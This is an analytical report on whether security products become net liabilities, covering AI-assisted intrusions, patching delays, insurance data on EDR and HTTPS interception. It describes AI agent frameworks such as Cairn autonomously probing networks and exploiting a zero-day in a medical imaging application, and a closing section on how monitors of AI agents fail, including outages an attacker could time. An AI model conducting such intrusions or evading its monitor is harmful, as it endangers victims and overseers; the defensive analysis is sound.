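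In October, attackers exploited a flaw that AI had discovered in Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files over the web. The flaw lets an outsider gain administrator access and run programs on the server (Arghire, 2026, *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI*). HFS is not a security product either. AI's known role was finding the flaw, and the attackers may have learned about it once it was public.

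The clearest case of AI agents finding a flaw during an attack is a campaign against universities in East Asia, which Amazon described in November. The attacker, who wrote in Chinese, used Cairn, a free framework in which several AI agents work towards a goal that a person states in plain language. The attacker supplied network addresses and asked for access to the machines. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agents then planned and adjusted the attack without a person choosing each step.

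Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes AI agents that failed for most of a day, with one attempt taking 148 actions over 16 hours. In another attempt, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. A VPN server was among the systems that withstood the guessing.

The agents finally got in through an unreported flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging application. They went from exploring the application to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes. The attacker then used the same flaw at a second university. The application's developers have fixed the flaw, and Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that CISA has added it to the KEV catalogue.

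The 11-minute figure is a little misleading because it leaves out the day of failure that came before. But the campaign shows how an agent might choose its way in. These agents tried whatever they could reach and got in through the weakest system, whereas a person who specialises in VPN gateways would look for VPN gateways. If more attackers work this way, security products will become the main way in only where they are the easiest systems to break into.

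### Which targets were security products

The table adds a case from July 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used a model from DeepSeek to select targets and attempt break-ins.

| Case | What the attackers got into or planned to attack | Security product? | AI's known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate campaign | Firewalls | Yes | Planning and tools, with no flaw exploited |
| Zero-day reported in May | Web-based administration tool | No | Finding and exploiting a new flaw |
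| DeepSeek case | Citrix NetScaler devices and Marimo notebooks | NetScaler in part, Marimo no | Selecting targets |
| Rejetto HFS | File-sharing server | No | Finding a new flaw |
| Cairn campaign | Medical imaging application | No | Finding and exploiting a new flaw |

Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that an attacker using AI stole data from three NetScaler devices and ran commands on 11 Marimo notebooks, which are data analysis tools. NetScaler devices distribute traffic between servers and can also act as VPN gateways. The AI sifted through targets in minutes, a job that would have taken a person hundreds of hours, but its own attempts to break in failed. The successful attacks seem to have been manual. Andy Piazza of Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that investigated, still thinks AI made the campaign much faster and larger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese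 Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

None of the new flaws that AI found in these cases was in a security product. The PHP2Shell attacks on Palo Alto Networks firewalls come closest to an exception, because the attackers had AI tools on their servers, but nobody has shown what those tools did.

I wouldn't read much into the pattern yet, because three flaws are very few, and the administration tool and the imaging application are both open-source, so anyone can give a model their source code. Fortinet's tests suggest that firmware was harder for models to search, at least in the first half of 2026. But attackers are trying to search it. Google saw a group linked to China ask Gemini to help look for flaws in TP-Link router firmware that would let in an outsider without a login. Routers aren't security products, but the same method would work on a firewall's firmware.

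These cases also over-represent careless attackers. Amazon learned about the FortiGate and Cairn campaigns because both attackers had left their own servers open to the internet. Investigators could easily miss a more careful group's use of AI, as they may have in the Ivanti attack.

### Judgements about 2026

Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Google, which owns Mandiant, used much stronger language in November 2026. The web page for Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) is headlined "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The full report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several agents act on their own.

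Google's main new case was an attack by Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent. Google considers it the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Such tools give up stealth for speed and leave many traces.

Other attackers have adopted similar tools. Google has seen Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and Gambit Security documented a criminal group using it against online retailers. Attackers have also used Artex, a comparable tool, against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. The FBI warned about it in November.

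These judgements don't really conflict with Mandiant's, because Mandiant was describing what caused a year's breaches and Google was describing what some attackers can now do. Neither gives the share of 2026 breaches that would not have happened without AI, and there are too few cases so far to estimate it.

Greig quotes Moses, the Amazon security chief, who says an agent can finish its work "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert". The noise these tools make therefore helps only an organisation that has a system monitoring for it, and that system may have to block an attack without waiting for a person. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, offers advice on dealing with intrusions at this speed.

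### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant's mean time to exploit, the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw, was minus seven days in 2025. On average, the first known attack came a week before the patch. For example, the mean would be minus seven if attackers first used one flaw 30 days before its patch, another four days after and a third five days after.

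In that example, prompt patching would still have protected owners against two of the three flaws. A few zero-days that attackers kept secret for a long time can easily pull down a mean. The flaw behind PEERSTITCH may have been in use for 19 months before Fortinet fixed it. Combining that flaw with 70 others that attackers first used a day after the patch would give a mean of about minus seven days. The figure therefore doesn't show that patching is usually too late.

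Rapid7 used the median, which is less sensitive to such outliers, and found that the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. But CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of an attack, which can take a while to emerge. The flaw in Cisco's firewall management server entered the catalogue 15 days after publication, long after a ransomware gang had begun using it. The fall in the median could also be partly due to CISA working faster.

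Both figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers use, and neither separates security products from other software. They also describe a period before AI could have had much effect. Attackers already seem to want AI to speed up this step. Google watched APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked.

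### How long owners take

Owners are much slower to fix flaws. Eclypsium quotes Verizon's 2026 finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list in 2025, compared with 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fixed 12% of the flaws before CISA listed them, down from 17%.

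The 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed. If three-quarters were never fully fixed, the typical flaw stayed open much longer.

Organisations seem to have fixed a smaller share of these flaws because they had more to fix, not because they made less effort. The median organisation had 50% more of them than in the previous year. If it had fixed the same number as before, the share fixed would have fallen from 38% to about 25%, which is almost exactly what happened. This calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that the number of flaws an organisation can fix hardly grew. If AI adds to the list of exploited flaws, the share fixed could fall again even if organisations work just as hard.

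US federal agencies have tighter patching deadlines, but these don't guarantee that flaws get fixed. SANS reports that in November 2025 CISA found Cisco firewalls that agencies had marked as patched but had updated to a version still vulnerable to the attacks.

### Why appliances are slow to fix

Installing a firewall update often means restarting the device, which disconnects everything behind it until it is running again. Owners tend to wait for a quiet night or weekend, so the update is delayed, and they may want to test it first. A large company can run two firewalls and update them one at a time, but a small company may have only one firewall and nobody on staff who is confident about updating it.

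The owner also has to wait for the maker to release a patch, as with the PHP2Shell fixes. Only the maker can rebuild an appliance's firmware. Eclypsium (2025) describes this dependence as "total reliance on vendor-issued patches".

Eclypsium's InfraTrust report for November 2026 covers 373 advisories published between 15 October and 19 November by 23 makers of network and other infrastructure products. Of these, 38 fixed flaws listed in the KEV catalogue, and 33 of the 38 concerned third-party components bundled into the product, mainly PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH, according to ThreatRoundup.

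This doesn't mean that seven-eighths of the exploited flaws were in borrowed code. When PHP has a flaw, every maker that uses PHP publishes its own advisory, so a few flaws can account for most of the 33. The count also includes companies such as Lenovo and HP, whose products mostly aren't security products. The makers' own code remains a serious problem too. The report's list of urgent patches includes several flaws specific to one maker's product, such as one that attackers used to crash Cisco's firewalls.

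Still, the count shows that customers depend heavily on how quickly a maker passes on other people's fixes, and auditing its own code can't speed that up. PHP published 18 more advisories on 19 November, before several makers had finished their PHP2Shell updates. A buyer could reasonably care more about how long a maker takes to rebuild its firmware than about how many flaws its AI has found.

The volume is growing too. InfraTrust's August report counted 1,051 vulnerabilities across 118 new advisories, compared with 3,880 vulnerabilities in November. The two counts may not be fully comparable, since August's left out 74 revised advisories. *Eclypsium flags 1,051 CVEs in infrastructure advisories* (Salivio, 2026) reports that an outsider could exploit only 40 of the August flaws remotely without a login, so most were of little use for getting in. The job is manageable for an owner who can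 identify those 40, but treating all 1,051 alike may well mean patching the dangerous ones too late.

Replacing an unsupported product can take months even after everyone agrees it's necessary, because the owner has to choose a new one, pay for it and move years of settings across.

### When a vendor's search helps the owner

Juniper provides a recent example of the risk in publishing a fix. On 28 October 2026, it released updates for its Session Smart Conductor, a management server for routers. The title of Juniper's bulletin, linked in CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Juniper Networks* (2026), describes the flaws as "internally discovered" and does not mention AI. About four weeks later, Juniper confirmed that attackers had exploited one of the flaws, which gives full control of the server (Arghire, 2026, *Critical Juniper Session Smart Conductor Flaw Exploited in Attacks*).

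ThreatRoundup's *Juniper SD-WAN Conductor Bug Exploited* (2026) reports that Juniper knows of at least one attack, and that CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the update. Juniper hasn't disclosed when the attack happened, so the public facts fit two accounts. If it happened after 28 October, the attackers may have learned about the flaw from the fix, and an owner who updated promptly would have been safe. If it happened earlier, Juniper's search ended a secret attack that might otherwise have continued for months.

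A rough calculation shows what decides whether such a search helps. Take a flaw that lets an outsider into a firewall, and compare two cases:

- The maker finds the flaw and publishes a fix. Assume a 50% chance that attackers then exploit it, starting five days later.
- The maker doesn't search. Attackers find the flaw on their own with probability r, use it secretly for 30 days, and continue after the maker discovers the attacks and releases a fix.

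If an owner takes T days to install the fix or replace the device, the expected number of days exposed to attack is 0.5 × (T − 5) with the search, or zero if T is below five. Without the search, it is r × (30 + T). All these inputs are assumptions, though the five days are close to Rapid7's median. Attackers took four days to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw that an AI agent had found.

| Days the owner takes | With the maker's search | Without it, r = 20% | Without it, r = 40% |
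|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 43 | 19 | 15 | 29 |
| 200 | 98 | 46 | 92 |

An owner who patches in three days gains from the search whether r is 20% or 40%. An owner who takes 43 days, the median Verizon reports, is slightly worse off at 20%, breaks even at 26% and is better off at 40%. An owner who needs 200 days to replace an unsupported device loses at both values, because the search gives attackers information but doesn't give the owner a fix.

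AI probably raises r, and a higher r strengthens the case for searching for flaws, as it did in Rescorla's inequality. At an r of 50%, searching would help every owner, even the slowest to patch.

AI may also shorten the five days attackers need. If they needed only one, the expected exposure of an owner who patches in 43 days would rise from 19 days to 21, and that of an owner who patches in three days would rise from zero to one. Faster exploits would therefore make careful owners less safe but would matter little to owners who already patch late.

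The 50% chance of attack is also far too high for most flaws that audits find, since so few published flaws lead to known attacks. If the chance were 10% for a firewall flaw, an owner who takes 43 days to patch would have an expected exposure of about four days with the search, and the search would help even at an r of 20%.

The calculation also treats every day of attack as equally dangerous. Secret attacks tend to hit a few chosen targets, whereas many criminals may join in once a flaw is public. A small company is in more danger during the public phase, so publication may harm it more than the table suggests. For a foreign ministry, the secret phase may be much worse, so a search that ends it early would be worth more.

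Makers can avoid much of this trade-off by searching new code for flaws before they sell it, since a flaw that never reaches customers needs no patch. For code already in use, they could make updates install automatically, as endpoint agents mostly do, or at least without a long interruption. If a typical owner patched in three days instead of 43, the exposure in the table would fall from 19 days to none, even if the maker's search did not improve.

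## Studies of the protection security products give

Patching speed and AI searches for flaws mostly affect q, the yearly chance of a break-in through the product. Whether the product is a net liability also depends on b, the share of intrusions it prevents. Researchers have measured b much less often than q. A prevented intrusion leaves no breach report or insurance claim, so the best way to estimate b is to compare organisations that have the product with similar ones that don't.

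### Insurance claims with and without EDR

Marsh McLennan, which arranges insurance and sells advice on risk, has made the largest comparison of this kind. It asks organisations hundreds of questions about their security. Its 2023 report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, matched the answers with US insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021, which also include reported incidents that caused no insured loss. For each security measure, the company divided the incident rate of organisations without it by the rate of those with it, so a ratio above 1 means that organisations with the measure had a lower incident rate.

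| Measure | Ratio of incident rates | Organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings across systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
| Central security monitoring, in-house or outsourced | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 1.67 | 88% |
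| Target of patching critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

A ratio of 2.23 means that organisations with endpoint security had 55% fewer incidents than those without it. This is close to the net effect a buyer wants to know, because the incidents include any break-ins through the endpoint product itself. But the ratio doesn't measure what the incidents cost.

The ratios can't be taken as the effect of each measure, though. Patching critical flaws quickly should help at least as much as patching the less serious ones, yet its ratio is lower. Only a quarter of organisations aimed to patch the less serious flaws within a week, and they were probably careful in other ways too. Organisations that required multi-factor authentication for all administrator accounts had slightly more incidents than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. The extra login step is very unlikely to have caused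 break-ins. Larger organisations may be more likely both to require it and to have an incident.

An organisation's size could therefore make EDR look less effective than it is, and good management could have the opposite effect. Marsh McLennan also assessed each measure separately, so some of the apparent benefit of endpoint security may come from the monitoring that often accompanies it. The highest ratio, 5.58, relies on the 4% of organisations that lacked the tools, which would be only 40 in a sample of 1,000.

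A 2025 update used answers from thousands of organisations. By then 91% had EDR, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), which left few without it for comparison. Marsh McLennan therefore looked at the share of each organisation's computers that had EDR. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in coverage went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Organisations that let EDR block activity rather than only report it did better still, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

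If the 10% reductions compound, full coverage would lower the risk by about 34% compared with none. I trust this estimate more than the 55% figure because much of the 34% comes from comparing EDR owners with each other. It may still be too high, since a company that manages to install an agent on every laptop probably maintains its other systems well too.

In the update, organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, although rehearsals do little to keep attackers out. Marsh suggests that rehearsals lead organisations to improve their other defences. A quick response may also stop a small intrusion from becoming a serious one. Either way, a measure can be linked to a difference of this size without itself blocking any attacks.

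Marsh McLennan has less reason than an EDR vendor to exaggerate what EDR does. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, makes a similar point about insurers, who want to reduce every kind of loss, whereas a vendor's warranty covers only its own product. But Marsh McLennan sells advice on which measures to adopt, and a finding that none of them mattered would hurt that business.

The evidence for managed detection and response (MDR) is weaker. The 2023 study combined outsourced monitoring with companies' own security teams, so its ratio of 2.19 doesn't measure the effect of MDR alone. At-Bay found that its MDR customers filed no claims for Akira ransomware attacks, but that finding probably rests on very few cases.

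### Laboratory tests and missing trials

In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) tested eleven leading endpoint products against four simulated attacks that began with deceptive emails. The products failed to prevent or record most of the attacks. The researchers worked at a Greek university and a research centre, so they had less reason than a vendor to favour any product.

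EDR may still stop half or more of real intrusions. Karantzas and Patsakis designed their attacks to avoid attention, as a skilled espionage group would, and many criminals are less careful. They also tested the products without the other defences and experienced staff that a large company would have. They warn readers not to choose a product based on the results, which are now five years old. The test shows that b depends on the attacker, so b could fall if AI makes ordinary criminals more skilled.

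None of these studies assigned products at random. Marsh McLennan's has a comparison group, but the organisations in it chose their own defences. The laboratory test has no group of unprotected organisations. Much of the advice buyers receive has even less support. For example, the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) uses Verizon's breach counts to recommend the centre's own list of security measures, without comparing organisations that follow the list with ones that don't.

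A randomised trial is possible but would have to be large. An insurer could give free MDR to randomly chosen customers. If MDR halved their risk of ransomware from Coalition's rate of 0.32% a year, the trial would need about 15,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. That is three-quarters of At-Bay's customers. Several insurers could run the trial together, or one could run it for longer.

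### Products that weakened encrypted connections

There is strong evidence that some antivirus programs and corporate network devices weakened part of their users' security by inspecting encrypted (HTTPS) web traffic. These products end the browser's encrypted connection, read the content and open a second connection to the website.

Browsers are designed to reject anyone who does this by checking each site's certificate, a digital proof of identity. To get around the check, the product's installer or the company's administrators add a certificate to the computer so that the browser trusts the product. The browser can then no longer verify the real website, so the user depends on the product to do it properly.

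Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way to detect interception from the website's side. A browser opens an encrypted connection by sending a list of the encryption methods and other features it supports, and each browser's list is distinctive. If a connection is labelled as coming from Chrome but has a list that Chrome would never send, another program has probably intercepted it.

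They applied this test to 7.75 billion connections from 2015 and 2016, then graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with what the browser would have offered by itself. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure | Share of all connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
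| Online shops | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

The 97% figure for Firefox is a poor guide to security products, because almost half of the intercepted connections came from Android software that the researchers couldn't identify. The 32% figure for the online shops is probably more representative, because antivirus programs accounted for 58% of the interceptions there that the researchers could trace to a product, and corporate devices for 35%. Interception modestly improved security for some people with old browsers.

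Corporate devices did worse than antivirus programs, making 62% of the connections they intercepted less secure and leaving 58% with severe vulnerabilities. In direct tests, 11 of the 12 corporate devices with their default settings exposed connections to known attacks, and 18 of 20 products that run on users' computers reduced security. Some products failed to check websites' certificates properly, so they could have accepted an impostor's site as genuine.

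Durumeric and colleagues measured weaknesses, not attacks. To exploit a weakness, an attacker would usually have to get between the user and the website, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network. The researchers also didn't count how much malware the products caught by reading the traffic, so the study can't show that the products did more harm than good.

However, the researchers found 16 security products, including Windows Defender and Norton Security, that did not intercept encrypted traffic, so buyers had an alternative. The fair comparison is between antivirus with interception and antivirus without it, so only the extra malware that interception catches counts in its favour.

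Later researchers have mostly agreed that interception weakens connections. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018) tested corporate devices more thoroughly, with 32 tests of how they check certificates. For the five products that both studies covered, its results differed from the earlier ones in only a few ways. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) describes overwhelming agreement that the weakening is significant.

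The numbers are old, though. A new version of the encryption standard dropped the broken methods in 2018, and makers have had a decade to fix the products tested in early 2016. There seems to be no newer measurement on the same scale, since *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) still cites the 2017 interception rates. The proxy it describes follows the recommendations of Durumeric and colleagues, including proper certificate checks, so products can intercept traffic more carefully than they did in 2016. But interception will still add code that reads data from untrusted sources, and AI can now search such code for flaws cheaply.

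### What large owners and governments have decided

Some people who run large networks are already frustrated with their perimeter devices. Pat Opet of JPMorganChase, who said that half of the bank's recent critical vulnerabilities were on these devices, told the same conference in 2026 that they "are becoming our greatest weakness". Eclypsium reports that Opet blamed old designs hidden inside "opaque devices" that network and security companies supply.

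This argument concerns the design of sealed appliances as much as the number of flaws in them. Even if AI helped makers fix most of those flaws, owners still couldn't see an intruder who got in through one that remained.

However, Opet doesn't treat the cloud as an easy solution. In a 2025 open letter, Opet called for ways to adopt cloud services while "protecting customers from their providers' vulnerabilities". According to Banking Dive, one of the letter's concerns is that modern login systems connect outside services directly to a company's sensitive internal resources. JPMorganChase experienced the risk of depending on a supplier when the CrowdStrike outage disrupted its trading. The bank's published advice, *Fortifying the enterprise*, is a plan for keeping internet-facing systems and maintaining them better, in which organisations fix those systems first and test patches before installing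 them.

The US government has focused on devices that no longer get patches. In February 2026, CISA issued a directive that requires civilian federal agencies to update or replace unsupported edge devices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* sets out the deadlines:

- Immediately: move devices to a supported version where one exists.
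- Within 3 months: report any devices on CISA's list of unsupported models.
- Within 12 months: remove the devices on that list.
- Within 18 months: remove all other unsupported edge devices.
- Within 24 months: have a permanent process for finding devices and replacing them before support ends.

The first removal deadline is in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the directive has reduced break-ins. CISA and its partners urge other organisations to follow it. The directive doesn't call for removing firewalls or VPN gateways that still receive patches.

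The directive exempts cloud services approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud providers. But those services may contain the same kinds of device. In October 2025, CISA issued an emergency order about products from F5, which makes equipment that distributes network traffic. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) asked cloud providers to check whether their approved services contained affected devices. An agency that moves to the cloud may therefore still depend on a device that someone else is responsible for patching.

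### Replacing SSL VPNs

In 2024 Norway's National Cyber Security Centre recommended that organisations replace all SSL VPN products by the end of 2025, after years of warnings about critical flaws. An SSL VPN uses the same encryption as websites and often lets staff log in through a web page. SoS-VO's *Norway Recommends Replacing SSL VPN to Prevent Breaches* gives an earlier deadline, the end of 2024, for critical infrastructure and organisations covered by Norway's Safety Act.

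The Norwegian centre's preferred replacement for SSL VPNs is IPsec, a set of open standards for encrypting network traffic, with IKEv2, which authenticates the two ends and sets up the keys. TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* explains that SSL VPNs have no common standard, so each maker builds its own version and makes its own mistakes. The centre also thinks IPsec has a smaller attack surface. US agencies had already given similar advice, according to ITPro's *NSA and CISA offer new security guidance for VPNs*.

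The reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a record of attacks that doesn't show how many users each type of VPN had. SSL VPNs may have suffered more attacks partly because more companies exposed them, and attackers could switch to IPsec if customers do. The centre acknowledges that IPsec products have flaws too. In June 2026 the Dutch cyber security centre, NCSC (2026), reported flaws in Check Point VPNs that used IKEv1, the older version of the key-exchange standard. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks each used AI to search for flaws and found a severe one in code that sets up encrypted VPN connections.

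On 17 April 2025, Fortinet released a version of its firewall software that no longer supports the main form of SSL VPN, in which a program on the user's computer sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Fortinet's *SSL VPN tunnel mode to IPsec VPN migration* tells customers to set up IPsec before they upgrade, because the old settings don't carry over. Customers who aren't ready to switch have a reason to postpone the upgrade, which could delay security fixes.

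Fortinet still offers the form of SSL VPN that works through a web page, now called "Agentless VPN". BOLL's *FortiOS 7.6.3* (2025) notes that it remains only on Fortinet's larger, rack-mounted models. Fortinet had already removed both forms of SSL VPN from models with 2 GB of memory or less.

Customers are switching from SSL VPN to IPsec, but there seems to be no public before-and-after data on whether this reduces break-ins. Jönköping University's *New VPN Solution* (2026) describes such a move and says that SSL VPNs have more known security problems. Neither that paper nor Fortinet's migration guide gives figures for attacks before or after the switch.

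Counting attacks before and after companies replace a product could mislead, because companies often replace a product after an attack, and most would have had fewer attacks the following year even if they had kept it. Fortinet's changes allow a better test, because the company withdrew SSL VPN from its smallest firewalls based on how much memory they had, not on whether their owners had been attacked. An insurer could compare claims from owners of those models with claims from owners of slightly larger ones, before and after the withdrawal. If claims fell much further in the first group, the switch away from SSL VPN probably helped.

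### Keep, harden, replace or remove

The table sets out the main options for a product that still gets patches. An unsupported one should go in any case.

| Product | Keep and harden | Move to a cloud service | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | Patch within days and require a second login step | The provider patches it, but one flaw may expose many customers | Reasonable if nobody needs remote access to the internal network |
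| Firewall | Close the management page to the internet | Some filtering can move, but the office still needs a device to connect it | Leaves the machines behind it easier to reach |
| Management server | Allow access only from administrators' machines where possible | Suits laptops that connect from anywhere | Makes consistent settings harder to maintain |
| Endpoint agent | Cover every computer and turn on blocking | Only its management server can move | Leaves the computer unwatched unless another product takes over |
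| Vulnerability scanner | Limit its stored credentials | The provider updates it, but may then hold those credentials | Makes missing patches harder to find |

Hardening is often the cheapest first step. Finland's cyber security centre (NCSC-FI, 2025) advised owners to take the management pages of network devices off the public internet. Doing so would have blocked the logins in the FortiGate campaign. Enforcing secure settings also had the highest ratio in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study, but that ratio is among the study's least reliable.

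Moving to the cloud mainly helps with patching, as it did for customers of Trend Micro's hosted Apex One server in August 2025. A small company that takes 43 days to install a fix could gain a lot from a provider that does it in one. A bank with a large security team gains less and loses some of its ability to investigate an intrusion.

The risk that all of a provider's customers are hit at once matters more to insurers and governments than to a single buyer. Hospitals, for example, could divide themselves among several providers, but that helps only if the providers don't rely on the same underlying software.

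The owner of a VPN gateway is mostly choosing between ways to let staff work from home, since a cloud service or another type of VPN does this too. The decision therefore depends on q and k, the chance and relative cost of a break-in through each option. The gateway could fairly easily become a net liability, because an alternative only has to be somewhat safer and not too expensive. At-Bay's ratios make this plausible but don't show how much safer switching would be.

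An endpoint agent is often the only thing monitoring a computer, so removing it gives up all the benefit of that monitoring. Attackers would also still have plenty of ways to gain higher privileges. Verizon found that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained them involved no exploited vulnerability, according to the Center for Internet Security.

Marsh McLennan's 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how common break-ins through EDR agents would have to become before removing the agents made sense. If full EDR coverage itself reduces incidents by 34%, and an incident through the agent costs the same as any other, new break-ins through agents would have to make up about a third of all incidents among EDR users. If half of the apparent benefit comes from better management, the threshold is about a sixth. Known cases in which attackers first got in through an agent are rare, so such incidents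 seem to be well below even the lower threshold. But investigators may miss some of them, and the threshold would be lower still if each one cost several times as much as an ordinary incident.

Customers with a badly flawed agent can also switch to another vendor's product or rely on the protection built into Windows. A particular EDR product could be worse than these alternatives long before EDR in general became a net liability. Customers who switch should have the new agent running before they remove the old one, since even a short gap leaves their computers unmonitored.

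## Evidence on AI monitors that guard AI agents

An AI monitor does for an AI agent roughly what EDR does for a laptop, but companies have used AI monitors for a much shorter time. Nearly all public incidents involve the software around the monitor, not the monitor itself.

### What a monitor reads, holds and can do

An agent works in a loop in which a model proposes an action, such as running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and gives the model the result. That software can also record the user's request, the agent's actions and their results. The monitor reads this record, and the access it needs depends on when it does so.

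OpenAI's monitor reads its coding agents' sessions afterwards, so it needs only a copy of the record and a way to alert staff. IT Brief Australia reports that a faster version could eventually check actions before the agents take them. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode already does this, so the software running the agent has to wait for the monitor's decision and act on it. A company can also put its checks in an AI gateway.

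The table separates the parts that people often lump together as "the monitor".

| Part | What it sees | What it typically holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor model | The text it receives | No keys | Produce a verdict |
| Software that runs the monitor | The record of the agent's work | Perhaps a key for one AI service | Raise an alarm or block an action |
| Logging software | Stored records of many sessions | Any secrets that appear in those records | Store and search the records |
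| AI gateway | All traffic to and from AI models | Keys for every AI service the company uses | Pass on, change or refuse requests |

A model only takes in text and produces text. If hostile text in the record misleads the monitor model, the attacker gets only a wrong verdict, unless the software around the model also lets it run commands or open web pages. An attacker who breaks into that software gains access to everything the software can access.

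Many companies run a gateway without a monitor, because gateways also track costs and let developers switch between AI providers. A break-in at a gateway therefore isn't necessarily evidence against monitors.

### Three failures and what they cost

Monitors miss some harmful behaviour. A miss lowers b, the share of incidents the monitor prevents, but doesn't give an attacker a new way in. Misses alone therefore can't make using a monitor worse than running the same agent without one, apart from the monitor's price.

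This comparison assumes the owner changes nothing else. If a company gives an agent more access because a monitor is watching it, that raises p, the yearly chance of a serious incident without the monitor. Auto mode took over approvals from a person, so it should be compared with a user who has stopped reading the requests.

OpenAI has published a little evidence about its monitor for AI agents. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as some that nobody had reported, and no real session reached the highest alert level. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases, because employees probably notice mainly the obvious ones.

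A monitor can also stop working. If agents need its approval to act, they halt during the outage. For a company that relies on agents all day, a few such outages a year could cost more than the incidents the monitor prevents. If agents can act without approval, they run unmonitored until the monitor recovers. Two random days without monitoring each year would reduce its benefit by only about 0.5%, but an attacker who could cause an outage would time it for an attack.

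The third failure is a takeover, in which an attacker gains control of the monitor's software or the gateway, along with its keys and data. Takeovers determine q, the chance of a break-in through the product, and k, the relative cost of such a break-in.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway from BerriAI that developers can also build into their own programs as a library. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public source of Python software.

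LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, the compromised vulnerability scanner, which LiteLLM used to check its software. The attackers apparently stole publishing credentials through the scanner, so a security product helped them reach the gateway's users.

Accounts of the scale differ.

| Source | Time the releases were available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
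| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably the most reliable source, because PyPI runs the service and blocked the releases. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of PyPI's download records, found about 1,020 downloads a minute, and PyPI's figures work out at about 780, so the two download totals differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. LiteLLM's advice also suggests that 40 minutes is too short, since its warning covers anyone who installed the software within a window of more than five hours.

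Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day and one company can account for hundreds of downloads. But many people received LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages they used depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version.

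The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. According to Trend Micro, it also made production systems running LiteLLM run out of memory and crash, which is the second kind of failure. FutureSearch says that a bug in the malware caused the crashes and that they exposed the attack. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM says that users of its cloud service and its official packaged gateway were safe. The packaged gateway specifies the exact version of each component, so it didn't pick up the new releases. The malicious releases mostly threatened people who had installed LiteLLM from PyPI, often as a library. The incident is good evidence that attackers value the secrets near this kind of software, but not an example of attackers taking over thousands of running gateways.

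Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim, according to SANS (2026). *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claims to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, but the company has not confirmed this.

Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The download figures make that plausible, but Mercor had just lost data and had some reason to stress that it wasn't alone.

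LiteLLM brought in Mandiant to investigate and paused its releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version.

### Exploited flaws in the gateway

The March attackers used stolen credentials. From April, other attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM's own code, and CISA added three of the flaws to the KEV catalogue within four months.

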